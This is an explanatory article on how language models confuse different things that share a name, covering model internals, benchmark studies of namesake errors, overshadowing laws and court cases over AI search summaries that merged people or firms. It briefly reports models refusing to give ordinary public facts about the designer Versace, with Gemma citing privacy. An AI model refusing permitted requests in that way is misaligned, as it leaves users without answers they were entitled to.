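# Shared names and stored facts: whether a language model's answers can be separated from its memorised knowledge

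## Names, facts and what it would mean to separate them

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people use them to look up facts. Sometimes the facts in a reply come from a document that the user or the software has supplied. Often they come only from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. *Parametric knowledge* means the facts that a model can state from its weights alone.

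Shared names complicate this sort of knowledge. For example, "cardinal" can mean a red songbird of eastern North America, a baseball team in St. Louis or an American football team in Arizona, among other things. Each of these is a *bearer* of the name. A model's *reading* is the bearer it takes the name to mean in a given prompt, and its *preferred reading* is the one it adopts when the prompt does not make clear which bearer is meant.

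If someone asks in which years of the 1940s the Cardinals won the championship, the answer depends on the team. The baseball team won in 1942, 1944 and 1946, and the football team, which then played in Chicago, won in 1947. A reply that listed all four years would be wrong, even though each date is correct for one of the teams, because neither team won in all of them. Such a reply would be a *namesake confusion*, an answer that gives facts about one bearer of a name as facts about another, or mixes facts about several. This example is an illustration, not a reported failure of a particular model.

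People have had trouble with this name too. From 1960 to 1987 the football club was based in St. Louis, so two teams shared even the full name "St. Louis Cardinals", and locals said "Football Cardinals" or "Big Red" to distinguish the football club from the baseball club. Anyone who keeps a list of facts can likewise give each thing that shares a name its own label. A language model has no such labels because of how it processes text.

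### From text to prediction

Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 to 200,000 entries. The model takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives the example "So long and thanks for", where the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. It answers questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely next token, and "Darwin" is a likely token after "Charles".

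The probabilities come from *pretraining*. The training software runs the model over an enormous body of text and computes a loss at each position, which Jurafsky and Martin define as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If "all" comes next in the example, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If the model had given "all" a probability of only 0.08, the loss would be about 2.53. The software then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats the process on more text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

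This one procedure has to teach many kinds of things, as Jurafsky and Martin show with a few unfinished sentences. Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires arithmetic, and completing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" requires a fact about Virginia Woolf. A sentence about someone surrounded by roses, dahlias and peonies requires knowing that all of these are flowers. If "he" follows "The professor said that" often enough in the training text, the model learns a prejudice. The loss is calculated the same way in every case. Developers usually follow pretraining with *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers.

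Most current models are *transformers*. A transformer first looks up each input token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The row is a vector, or list of numbers, that serves as the token's starting representation. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones. Each layer has two main parts.

*Attention* brings in information from other positions in the text. In the simplified form that Jurafsky and Martin give first, the output at position i is a weighted sum of the vectors up to that point:

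aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, with the sum running over every position j ≤ i.

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, and αᵢⱼ is the share it contributes. The model computes the shares by comparing the vector at position i with each of the others and scaling the results so that they add to one. Real models first multiply the vectors by learned matrices, and run many such comparisons in parallel. In a sentence about a walk along a pond, attention can carry information from "pond" to "bank", so that the vector for "bank" represents a shore rather than a lender.

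The *feed-forward block* is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention and the feed-forward block both add their output to the existing vector, so a token's vector accumulates context from layer to layer. Only attention allows one token to affect another token's vector.

### One string, several bearers

A transformer's embedding matrix has rows for tokens, but the model has no table with rows for things in the world, so it has no entry for the bird or for either team. Its layers have to distinguish them using the surrounding words. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) shows this happening with "Georgia" in the model Llama 2. Mentions of the country and of the US state were mixed together at the input and had separated clearly by the eighth layer.

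A capital letter can change the token, so "Cardinals" in the middle of a sentence may start from a different row than "cardinals" does. This can help distinguish a team from a bird, but not one team from the other, and it doesn't help at the start of a sentence.

One comparison is with a *knowledge base*, the kind of structured database of facts that search engines consult. *Machine Knowledge* (Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, distinguishes an entity's identifier, a string that denotes only that entity, from its labels, which people use and which may be ambiguous. Prince Hamlet has his own number in Wikidata, a public knowledge base. A fact stored under that number is about the prince, even though his label, "Hamlet", also fits his father, the play and a real castle.

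The ambiguity returns when somebody types a query. For "taj mahal", Weikum and colleagues explain, a search engine must choose between the Indian palace and an American musician with that stage name. It will mostly show the palace because far more people look for it, though the user's location or an earlier query about music can change the result. So a search engine also has a preferred reading, but it chooses that reading in a separate step, which an engineer can inspect and change without altering any facts about the palace. In a language model, the same weights produce both the choice of bearer and the facts about each one.

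Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, drew this contrast using GPT-3, then one of the largest models. It completed "Turing was a famous" with "mathematician", "computer" and "code", which belong to different bearers of the name, including the Turing machine. The researchers conceded that a knowledge base cannot resolve an ambiguous name by itself either. It can, however, keep the statements about each bearer apart. GPT-3 is long obsolete, and an example from 2021 is little evidence of how often today's models mix up bearers of a name, but the difference in construction it illustrates remains.

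Researchers have tried something close to giving a model a row for each entity. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, Heinzerling and Inui (2020) observed that work on models as stores of facts had covered only about 21,000 entities, those whose names occurred in common vocabularies. They explored three ways of representing entities that let a model handle millions. Enlarging the vocabulary alone would not help with the cardinals, because everyone with the same name would share the new row.

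That leaves context, which works only in combination with knowledge. In "Jordan holds the record of 30 points per match", an example from Weikum and colleagues, the name means the basketball player Michael Jordan. In a sentence about a forecast of 110 degrees, it means the country. The grammar doesn't show which is meant, so a reader has to know that basketball players score points and that countries have weather. Similarly, a reader needs to know something about birds, baseball and American football to tell what "cardinal" means next to "nest", "inning" or "quarterback".

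When the context gives few clues about which bearer of a name is meant, the model's answer may depend on how often each one appears in the training text. If one appears far more often than another, the model can give the common facts in place of the rare ones. *Overshadowing* is the suppression of a rarer fact by a more frequent one that shares its wording.

### The left-to-right rule

The sum in the attention formula stops at position i. Pretraining requires this because a model that had access to later positions would copy the next word instead of predicting it. The software sets the comparison score for every later position to minus infinity, which makes that position's share zero. Models built this way are called *causal* or *autoregressive*, and they are the most common language models today.

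Two sentences might both begin "Cardinals often", one about nesting in shrubs and the other about trading players. Under this rule, the model computes exactly the same vectors for those two words in both sentences, at every layer. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) states the general point that when texts share an opening, their representations of that opening are identical by construction, whatever follows.

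The model can still answer correctly, because later positions can attend to everything before them and the answer begins only after the last token of the prompt. The restriction applies to the name's own vector, which cannot use words that come after the name. The question "In American football, when did the Cardinals last win a title?" gives the clue before the name, so the layers can use it while they process the name. If "in American football" comes at the end of the question instead, they cannot. The meaning is the same to a person, but any disambiguation then has to happen at later positions.

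One way to test how much this rule hurts performance in practice is to give the model the prompt twice, so that every word in the second copy comes after the whole of the first. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that this beat the ordinary prompt in 47 of 70 tests, and lost in none, on versions of Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek that answered without reasoning first. With reasoning switched on, the effect ranged from neutral to slightly positive, possibly because reasoning models often learn to restate the request anyway. *PARTREP* (2026) finds that repeating only the least predictable tokens keeps most of the gain, while using about 59% of the memory that full repetition needs for stored context. These experiments used general benchmarks, not questions about shared names, so they are evidence that the rule hurts performance but not that it causes namesake confusion.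 Sakata and colleagues also entered each sentence twice and measured the name in the second copy, so their clean separation of the two Georgias describes a model that already had the full sentence available.

### Three meanings of separation

Suppose a model confuses the Cardinals, or has an outdated fact about one of them. Whether anyone can correct the answer without changing anything else depends on how far the model's ability to answer is separable from what it has memorised. "Separable" can mean at least three things, which are easy to mix up.

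Separating a model's answers from its memorised knowledge can mean having the model answer from supplied text, even when that text contradicts what it memorised. For example, in early 2026 the Arizona football team replaced its head coach, Jonathan Gannon, with Mike LaFleur. A model whose training text ended before that will name Gannon. The user can paste in a news report, or the software can find one by *retrieval*, which means fetching documents and placing them in the prompt before the model answers. The report then contradicts the fact stored in the weights, which is called a *knowledge conflict*, and a model that answers from the report will name LaFleur. This does not change the weights, since a prompt, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, changes only the context and the activity inside the network.

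*Knowledge editing* is a targeted change to a trained model, meant to alter one fact and leave the rest alone. After a successful edit, the model names LaFleur as Arizona's head coach with no document in the prompt. *Locality* is the degree to which the edit leaves unrelated answers unchanged, and an obvious one to check is who manages the St. Louis baseball team. Some related answers should change, however. LaFleur came from the Los Angeles Rams, so the model should also give a new answer about where Arizona's head coach worked before. A *ripple effect* is a change in the model's answers about related facts, whether or not it should follow from the edit.

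Razniewski and colleagues were pessimistic about such corrections. GPT-3 wrongly gave Warrington, rather than Wilmslow, as the town where Alan Turing died. They suspected that the error came from reports of a memorial plaque at Warrington Crescent in London, near his birthplace, but they could not confirm this because a model keeps no record of where a statement came from. They also had no indication of which weights to change. The only options they saw were heavy retraining or a list of explicit exceptions, and the list would amount to going back to a knowledge base. Most of today's editing methods are newer than this assessment, so it is more useful as a description of the difficulty than as a prediction of whether it can be overcome.

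*Removing facts and keeping the ability to reason.* *Unlearning* is training or editing meant to remove knowledge from a model. Ideally, a model could lose every fact about American football but still work out from a league table who finished first. This kind of separation is the most ambitious of the three, and it is unclear what counts as a fact to remove. "The square root of 4 is 2" looks like a memorised fact on its own, but like part of a skill when it is used in a calculation.

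Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others. A model that answers faithfully from a news report still has the old coach stored in its weights, and will name him again once the report is gone. Editing the weights to store the new coach doesn't show how the model handles documents, and may create another conflict when the club changes coaches again and a new report contradicts the edited fact. An edit also leaves the model's other knowledge in place, so it can't show what would remain if thousands of facts were removed at once. Bulk removal needs less precision than a single correction. A method could remove everything the model knows about football and still be unable to change one team's coach without disturbing facts about other teams.

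Answering from a supplied document is only an apparent exception. Thoroughly removing a model's stored facts about the Cardinals ought to make this easier, because none would remain to conflict with the document. But the model would still need knowledge to recognise whether the document is about the right Cardinals. Somebody who has never heard of quarterbacks or innings cannot tell from a match report which team it concerns, unless the report happens to name the sport. A model stripped of such facts would have the same difficulty.

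## Documented confusions between things that share a name

There seems to be no published case of a language model confusing a bird with the sports team named after it. The closest controlled evidence is about animals, fruits, people and places that share their names with companies. *To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on 49 such names. All six models are now obsolete, so their scores are not a good guide to current models. The test design is still useful because it checks separately whether a model knows about both things a name can refer to and whether it picks the right one when answering a question.

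### Forty-nine names that are also companies

The list has seven animals (including Jaguar and Puma), six fruits, eight mythological figures, ten people, eight places and ten abstract words such as Harmony. Sedova and colleagues first asked each model about both things that share each name, with prompts such as "Tell me about a company called Jaguar", and kept only the names for which all six models gave sensible answers about both. If a model later fails on one of these names, it can't be because the model had never encountered the thing in question, though it might still lack the particular fact.

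Next they looked for each model's preferred reading by giving it all the names in a category and telling it to group them by what they had in common, without mentioning animals or companies. All six models read the animals and fruits as animals and fruits, and the people and places as companies. For the mythological and abstract names, the result varied by model. This test is rather crude, because a list that includes Penguin, Lynx and Dove already suggests animals. It shows how a model reads the whole list, and not necessarily how it reads each name alone.

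In the main study, Sedova and colleagues asked for one property of each thing that shared a name. "Provide the founding year for Jaguar" was meant to get an answer about the carmaker, and "Provide the speed for Jaguar" an answer about the cat. Another version of each prompt added a type hint, such as "the company Jaguar" or "an animal Jaguar". They recorded which thing each answer was about, but did not check whether the date or speed was right. The table gives the percentage of answers about the intended thing.

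| Model | Preferred reading, no hint | Preferred reading, with hint | Alternative reading, no hint | Alternative reading, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 87.8 | 95.9 | 63.3 | 69.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.6 | 100.0 | 63.3 | 87.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 77.6 | 100.0 | 75.5 | 85.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.8 | 100.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o | 93.9 | 100.0 | 83.7 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 100.0 |
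| Average | 85.4 | 99.0 | 74.5 | 85.1 |

Across all prompts, the models chose the correct reading 85.3% of the time. When the prompt stated which type of thing it meant, the models made almost no errors on questions about the preferred reading, but they still got about 15% of cases wrong when the question was about the other reading.

Results varied by name in ways the averages don't show. When the prompt asked for the gender of "Amazon", five of the six models took the name to mean the company, and Mixtral replied that a company has no gender. All six got it right once the prompt said "mythological character". With "Boeing", no model gave a person's date of birth. Llama 3 gave the date on which William E. Boeing and a partner founded the company. Four of the six still failed when the prompt said "a person Boeing", and Mixtral objected that Boeing was a corporation, not a person. Yet when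 asked about the birth of "William E. Boeing", Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 both answered 1 October 1881. By contrast, all six models read "Disney" as a person without any hint, and Llama 3 gave Walt Disney's full name and date of birth, 5 December 1901.

Sedova and colleagues attribute these differences largely to popularity. The Wikipedia pages for the companies Amazon and Boeing have far more readers than the pages for their namesakes, while Walt Disney's page has more readers than his company's.

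Some of the failures, however, probably come from the questions. Cars have speeds too, so an answer about a Jaguar car is not obviously wrong. None of the six models took "speed for Jaguar" to mean the cat, but all of them did once the prompt said "an animal". For people, the hint sometimes made results worse. The number of models that read "Disney" correctly fell from six to three when the prompt said "a person Disney", and for "Versace" it fell from six to four. Models often declined to give details about "a person Versace", and Gemma cited privacy. Refusing to answer is a failure, but it is not much like mistaking a person for a firm.

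A founding year is a strong clue that "Dove" means the company, because birds don't have one. All six models took it to be the company when the prompt asked for its founding year, although the bird's Wikipedia page had over a thousand times as many views as the company's. Only three of the six took it to be the bird when the prompt asked for its speed. A decisive clue can evidently override a very large difference in popularity, but it doesn't always. Only two of the six gave the company reading when asked for the founding year of "Pegasus" or "Mars".

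The last study asked each model whether its own earlier answers were true. GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on 5 December 1901, then stated that he "was actually born on December 5, 1901". It did the same with Levi Strauss, and GPT-4o did it with Michele Ferrero, the Italian confectioner. The scored version asked for only Yes or No, and one Yes in five attempts counted as confirmation. GPT-3.5 confirmed none of the six birth dates it had supplied, and Mistral confirmed none of its ten.

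This result is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because the models were also told to answer No if they could not answer the question. A No could therefore mean that the date was false or that the model could not tell. The Disney exchange is stronger evidence, since GPT-3.5 contradicted itself within two sentences. It shows that a model's verdict on an answer can be less reliable than the answer, so asking a model to check its work may not catch namesake confusions.

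### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

The Boeing answers show that a model can have a fact in its weights and fail to use it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a general test to distinguish this failure from a missing fact. They take a question that a model has answered wrongly and vary the wording, the instructions and the token-sampling settings, without adding information. If any version produces the right answer, the model had access to the fact but applied it inconsistently, and they call the error a *semantic illusion*. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call the error a *confabulation* and conclude that the fact is probably absent or inaccessible. They separately count questions that the model never answers correctly but for which it expresses uncertainty at least once.

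They ran this test with trivia questions on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. About 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. When one of the instructions invited the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4%, mostly replaced by admitted uncertainty, while the share of semantic illusions hardly changed. The invitation often got the models to admit that they lacked a fact, but it did little to stop them from misapplying facts they had.

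The two kinds of error also respond differently to correction. Kim and colleagues tested seven methods for detecting signs of uncertainty in a model. Where these methods flagged a wrong answer, they corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that use outside knowledge corrected more of the confabulations, but still only about 20%.

An error counts as a semantic illusion if the model answers even one rephrasing of the question correctly. For the typical question in that group, Gemma answered only 17% of rephrasings correctly and Llama 13%, so the models have access to these facts only in a fairly weak sense. A question classed as a confabulation might also be answered correctly if it were rephrased again, so the test gives an upper limit on how much knowledge is out of reach.

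The main experiments did not involve shared names, and applying the test to such names takes an extra step. Rewording "Provide the date of birth for Boeing" as "When was William E. Boeing born?" strictly breaks the rule against adding information, because the full name shows which Boeing is meant. But the model still has to supply the date. A wrong answer about an ambiguous name can therefore come from a missing fact or from a question that doesn't make clear who or what it is about. If the date is already in the weights and the model is interpreting "Boeing" as a company, editing the date in would be pointless.

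### Newer models and names one letter apart

In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on more recent models. Their benchmark, AMBENCH, has over 12,000 real human names, each one letter away from the name of a place, an organisation, a syndrome, a mineral or a bacterium. The surname Adomite, for instance, differs by one letter from the mineral adamite. They put each name into two-sentence texts that could be about either a person or a thing, such as one in which somebody finds "traces of Adomite" at a work site. The models had to pick out the personal information, as they would if a company used them to remove names from its records.

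Eleven of the twelve models found at least 96% of a control set of common American first names. The twelve models found between 59% and 87% of the ambiguous names. Names that resembled minerals were the hardest, and GPT-5 found only 12% of them. In their reasoning, the models often mistook the person for the kind of thing the name resembled.

Newer models did better, but the gains were uneven. Gemini 1.5 Pro found 59% of the ambiguous names and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 81%. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, which Pham and colleagues tested after a conference had accepted their paper, found 92–93%. GPT-5 found 72%, only slightly more than GPT-4o's 69%, while the smaller GPT-5-mini found 86%. Pham and colleagues conclude that the best models may have closed the gap with specialised tools, and that the benchmark needs to be harder.

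It is debatable how many of the misses are errors. The texts fit a person or a thing by design, and a reader who doesn't know the name Adomite could reasonably guess that it is a mineral. Pham and colleagues also asked 204 volunteers to classify names that models often got wrong, and the volunteers recognised only 66% of them as people. It is more worrying that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave at least 10% of the names in every ambiguous category conflicting labels across five similar texts. Even a reasonable guess fails people who rely on the software to protect their identity if it leaves their name in the document.

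AMBENCH also leaves out shared names, the main subject here. Pham and colleagues removed every human name that exactly matched the name of something else, so its names resemble each other without being shared. One side result does concern shared names, and it comes from their test of the prompts behind Clio, a system that Anthropic uses to summarise conversations with its Claude models without revealing private details. The common first names, which were meant to be the easy ones, appeared in about 7.6% of the summaries. Most of these were names such as Austin and Virginia, which are also places. The look-alike names appeared in about 3.9% of summaries, but in 18.2% when the conversation contained a request to keep the name intact.

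Models have become much better at recognising that an unusual name belongs to a person. They would probably do better on the 49 company names from 2024 too, but the AMBENCH results don't establish this, because recognising that Adomite is a person doesn't require choosing between two known things that share a name and the facts about each.

### Real people and companies

In January 2026, someone searched Google for "Verlagshaus24", a trading name of a Munich publisher, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests after the name. The AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, described the company as known for dubious practices and mentioned subscription traps and ignored letters. Six days later, another overview stated that Verlagshaus24 was "also known as" Medienverlag24 and linked it to unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after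 phone calls that many customers could not remember.

The publisher and a subsidiary went to court, and on 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making most of these claims (LG München I, 2026). The publisher had supplied a sworn statement that it had no connection with the other companies, and Google offered no substantial evidence against it. None of the pages linked in the overview made the connection, and one of the main sources, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher. The court concluded that the overview contained new statements of its own, and held Google directly responsible for them.

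The judgment doesn't say what caused the mix-up. Similar names are the most likely explanation, but this is an inference. "Verlagshaus" means publishing house, "Medienverlag" means media publisher, and both names end in 24. The overview reproduced in LG München I presents them as two names for one firm. Another possible cause is that the companies had a subject in common. A later overview expressly warned users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company "mentioned in a similar context". Google submitted customer reviews that complained about the publisher's own subscriptions and customer service, and the search was about a scam. Because the names were similar but not identical, the case is closer to Adomite and adamite than to the two Cardinals.

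The injunction is provisional. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reported in June that the ruling was not yet final and that Google intended to appeal. The court treated the accusations as untrue for the purposes of the proceedings, a more limited finding than one made after a full trial.

The names in *Battle v. Microsoft* are more alike. Jeffery Battle, an American veteran and businessman who calls himself the Aerospace Professor, sued Microsoft in a federal court in Maryland in 2023. He alleged that Bing had combined his biography with the conviction of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who received an 18-year sentence for conspiring to wage war against the United States. In 2024 the court sent the dispute to arbitration without deciding whether the allegations were true. If Bing did produce the text he described, it falsely implied that roughly accurate information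 about two men was about the same man.

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert over a similar mistake. The Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled it in December 2025 after an AI summary on Google wrongly described him as a sex offender. MacIsaac said the claims came from articles about another man with the same surname. The First Nation later apologised.

This sort of harm can also occur without a shared name. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, complained that ChatGPT had named him as a guilty party in a bribery scandal that he had in fact reported. His own name appeared near words such as "bribery" and "prison" in many articles. The model seems to have identified the right man but misstated his role. Adding a middle name to the question would be unlikely to fix this, though it might well have helped Jeffery Battle.

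The problem also occurs outside language models. Pham and colleagues point out that major American credit agencies have marked people's files because their names resembled those of criminals on government sanctions lists. Separate identifiers in a database don't help if the software looks people up by name alone.

### Three types of error

These cases fall into three types, which are worth keeping apart because they would need different corrections.

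A *wrong reading* is an answer about a different bearer of the name from the one the user meant. Llama 3's date for the founding of Boeing is a clear example. The answer correctly presents the date as the company's, so a user who wanted the man's birthday can see what went wrong. The facts need no correction, but the model has to choose a different bearer or ask which one the user wants.

With *merged facts*, the answer attaches one bearer's facts to another or treats several bearers as one. Examples are the Munich overviews, the invented list of four Cardinals championships and, if Battle's allegation is right, the Bing text. This is the more dangerous type, because nothing in the answer shows the reader that there are two bearers. The fault is also harder to locate. The model may have combined facts that it stores correctly, the retrieval software may have fetched a page about the wrong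 bearer, or the facts may already be merged in the weights. Editing the weights could help only in the last case, if at all.

The third type is *denial that the other bearer exists*. Mixtral's reply that Boeing is not a person is one example. Sedova and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each name could mean anything other than the type of thing they had listed it under. Only Llama 3 answered yes for every name. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral answered no for all eight mythological figures, including Nike and Amazon. A simple lack of knowledge can't explain this, because both models had described the companies of those names when asked about them.

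A single answer can belong to more than one type. Mixtral's reply about Boeing also adopted the wrong reading, and would have done so even without the denial. The published figures mostly cover wrong readings, because Sedova and colleagues scored only which bearer of the name an answer was about. An answer that clearly referred to William Boeing but gave the company's founding date as his birthday would have counted as correct. Their 85.3% therefore does not measure how often models merge facts, the error that led to the lawsuits.

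## How training data makes one bearer of a name dominate

A model can learn a false answer from training text that contains only true sentences. Suppose 25 sentences correctly place the baseball Cardinals in Missouri, and one correctly places the football Cardinals in Arizona. A model that predicts the state from the shared words alone will give "Missouri" a probability of 25/26, or about 0.96, whichever sport is mentioned. It will therefore almost always place the football team in Missouri.

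Training puts only weak pressure on the model to use the sport. A model that ignores the sport has an average loss of about 0.16 on the final word, compared with zero for a model that uses it perfectly. At a ratio of 2:1 the loss would be 0.64, and at 100:1 only 0.06. The more one-sided the text is, the less a model reduces its loss by learning the word that distinguishes the two teams.

Older programs that match names in a text to knowledge-base entries had a similar weakness. All the systems tested in *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes* (2021) relied on how common each bearer was and did much worse on rarer bearers, which the paper calls overshadowed entities.

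### The overshadowing law

Zhang, Li and colleagues (*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, 2025) measured this effect in language models. They divide a fact into three parts: the tokens it shares with a rival fact, the tokens that distinguish it from that fact, and the answer. In the example above, the shared tokens are "The … Cardinals play in", the distinguishing tokens are "baseball" and "football", and the answers are the two states.

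The *recall rate*, RR, is the probability that the model gives the popular answer when the prompt contains the popular fact's distinguishing tokens. The *hallucination rate*, HR, is the probability that it gives the same answer when the prompt contains the rare fact's distinguishing tokens. The relative hallucination rate is

R = HR / RR

If a model answers "Missouri" 90% of the time for the baseball team and 27% of the time for the football team, R is 0.3. An R of 1 means the distinguishing word makes no difference. Dividing by RR matters because a model that has learned neither fact would rarely say "Missouri", and its low HR would look like success.

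To control the frequencies exactly, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on strings of random tokens. The popular facts outnumbered the rare ones by ratios from 2:1 to 100:1, with 100 sets of facts at each ratio. The paper's text puts the training data at 19.6 million tokens, although one of its tables gives 1.96 million. Either figure is tiny beside the trillions used for commercial models. R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of three quantities:

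R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

R(L) = β log(L/L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

P is the popularity ratio and S is the model's size. L is the total length of the shared and distinguishing tokens divided by the length of the distinguishing tokens, so it is large when a long prompt contains only one distinguishing word. The other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to the data.

Suppose, using invented figures, that R is 0.2 at a ratio of 5:1 and 0.4 at 25:1. Multiplying the ratio by five adds 0.2, so the law predicts 0.6 at 125:1, 1.0 at 3,125:1 and 1.2 at 15,625:1. But R cannot go much above 1 for a model that has learned the popular facts, because its RR is close to 1 and HR is a probability. The line must therefore flatten as R approaches 1, where the model ignores the distinguishing word completely. It must also flatten at the bottom, because the formula gives negative rates when P is below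 P_c, so the law describes at best the middle of a curve.

The researchers also used the lines from the random strings to predict errors in models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences about invented facts. The predictions missed by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, which is impressive for such different material. But the design of these tests makes the wrong answer rather reasonable. In one example, five unrelated events all have the answer "Dubai" and a sixth has "Istanbul", so the training data gives some evidence that the description doesn't matter. With a real shared name, the same clues ("baseball", "inning") appear repeatedly with the same bearer, so the model has a better chance to learn them. The law's constants may not carry over to such names.

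Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, based on an upper limit on a model's error on the popular facts that falls as the number of those facts grows. This helps explain why models learn popular patterns well, but it gives no direct information about errors on the rare facts, and the logarithm does not follow from it.

The evidence on prompt length from commercial models is anecdotal. When the researchers asked GPT-4o how likely a dead cat was to be alive after being left in Schrödinger's box, it answered 0%. When they described the box at greater length and mentioned only once that the cat was dead, it answered 50%, as in the original thought experiment with a live cat.

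### Model size and length of training

The formula for size implies that larger models overshadow more, but Sedova and colleagues' tests on released models seem to contradict this. Gemma 7B chose the right reading 77.6% of the time, Llama 3 70B 89.9% and GPT-4o 91.9%.

Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same data, with P and L both at 5:1. Sedova and colleagues compared released models, which differ in training text and fine-tuning as well as size, so their figures cannot isolate the effect of size. Their task also used real names, so a large model's wider knowledge can help it use clues such as a founding year. That knowledge can't help with the random strings Zhang and colleagues used, because they have no meaning.

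Better training data can't be the whole explanation, though. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier finding that accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size across the BLOOM models, which share a training corpus.

The stage of training probably explains more. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained models of 70 million to 2.8 billion weights and also measured R, using random strings, after every pass through the data. R often rose to nearly 100% early in training and then fell to zero. At first the popular facts made up most of the loss, so training concentrated on them. Once the model had learned those, the rare facts made up much of the remaining loss, and training shifted to them. The larger models began to overshadow sooner but also recovered faster. A large model can therefore look worse or better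 than a small one depending on when the researcher stops training.

This is the most serious challenge to the law as a general rule. Huang, Yan and colleagues even found that models recovered faster when the popularity ratio was higher, partly because a dataset of fixed size then contains fewer rare facts to learn. Zhang and colleagues say they trained their models until they converged, so it is unclear why they found a lasting effect. The amount and variety of text in commercial pretraining may prevent full recovery. Huang, Yan and colleagues found that recovery took longer with larger datasets.

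A model's size also affects whether it retains a rare fact between encounters. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained small artificial networks on a mixture of 32 tasks. In their theory, a feature's usefulness is its task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task. A network with room for N features keeps the N most useful, so common tasks fill a small network. In one experiment, they withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time. Small networks learned it briefly each time it appeared, then lost it when the common tasks resumed. Large networks had already learned the common tasks well, so further training on those tasks changed the weights less and did not erase the rare one. Among language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, only the larger ones learned the rare and complex tasks.

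Larger models seem to learn the dominant pattern sooner and, given enough training, to learn the exceptions better. The finding that larger models overshadow more comes from a narrow experiment and is a poor guide to a current chatbot. But larger models still make errors. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), failures to recognise the entity fell from 54.75% among models of 8 to 32 billion weights to 11.91% among larger commercial ones. Errors of detail fell much less. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) similarly found that larger models answered more questions correctly but did not consistently hallucinate less.

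### Popularity against clues

The law treats popularity and length separately and leaves out how informative a clue is. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula that includes it. If a model weighs associations as they occur in its training text, the odds of a right answer over a wrong one depend on the product of two ratios. The first compares how common the two associations are overall, and the second compares how strongly the words of the question go with each.

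For example, suppose the baseball Cardinals are mentioned 25 times as often in the text as the football Cardinals, and "quarterback" appears 500 times as often with the football team, relative to each team's total mentions. The odds are then 500/25, or 20 to 1, in favour of the football team. "Won the title" fits both teams equally well, so it leaves the odds at 25 to 1 in favour of the baseball team. This would explain how a founding year outweighed the bird's popularity in the "Dove" test. The formula is a useful way to picture the competition, but it rests on an assumption about how models weigh evidence and has not been established by measurement.

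Tong and colleagues tested the part about frequency. They made up 50 pairs of people who shared several facts, then trained three existing models further while varying how often one shared fact appeared with one person rather than the other. In all three models, the more often the fact appeared with one person, the more the answers shifted towards that person. The fitted slope was 0.054 for Llama 3.2, 0.221 for Qwen2.5 and 0.531 for Ministral 3. This supports the direction of the overshadowing effect and shows that frequency can cause it. The experiment doesn't test the logarithm, because it varied a dose from 0 to 1 instead of a ratio. The tenfold spread in slopes also suggests that no single set of constants will fit every model.

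Strong associations are not errors in themselves. Tong and colleagues used questions about pairs of similar scientists. They measured how much more often a model mentioned a keyword that fitted both scientists when describing one than when describing the other. The gap was about as large for questions the model answered correctly (0.319) as for those it got wrong (0.337). In wrong answers, however, the influential keywords were more often split between the two candidates.

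In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) report results that conflict with a simple popularity account. Each of their 2,925 questions gives a description that fits two scientists, plus one fact that rules out one of them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. In 61% of the errors made by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its low reasoning setting, the model correctly answered separate questions about both relevant facts. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, most models made no errors.

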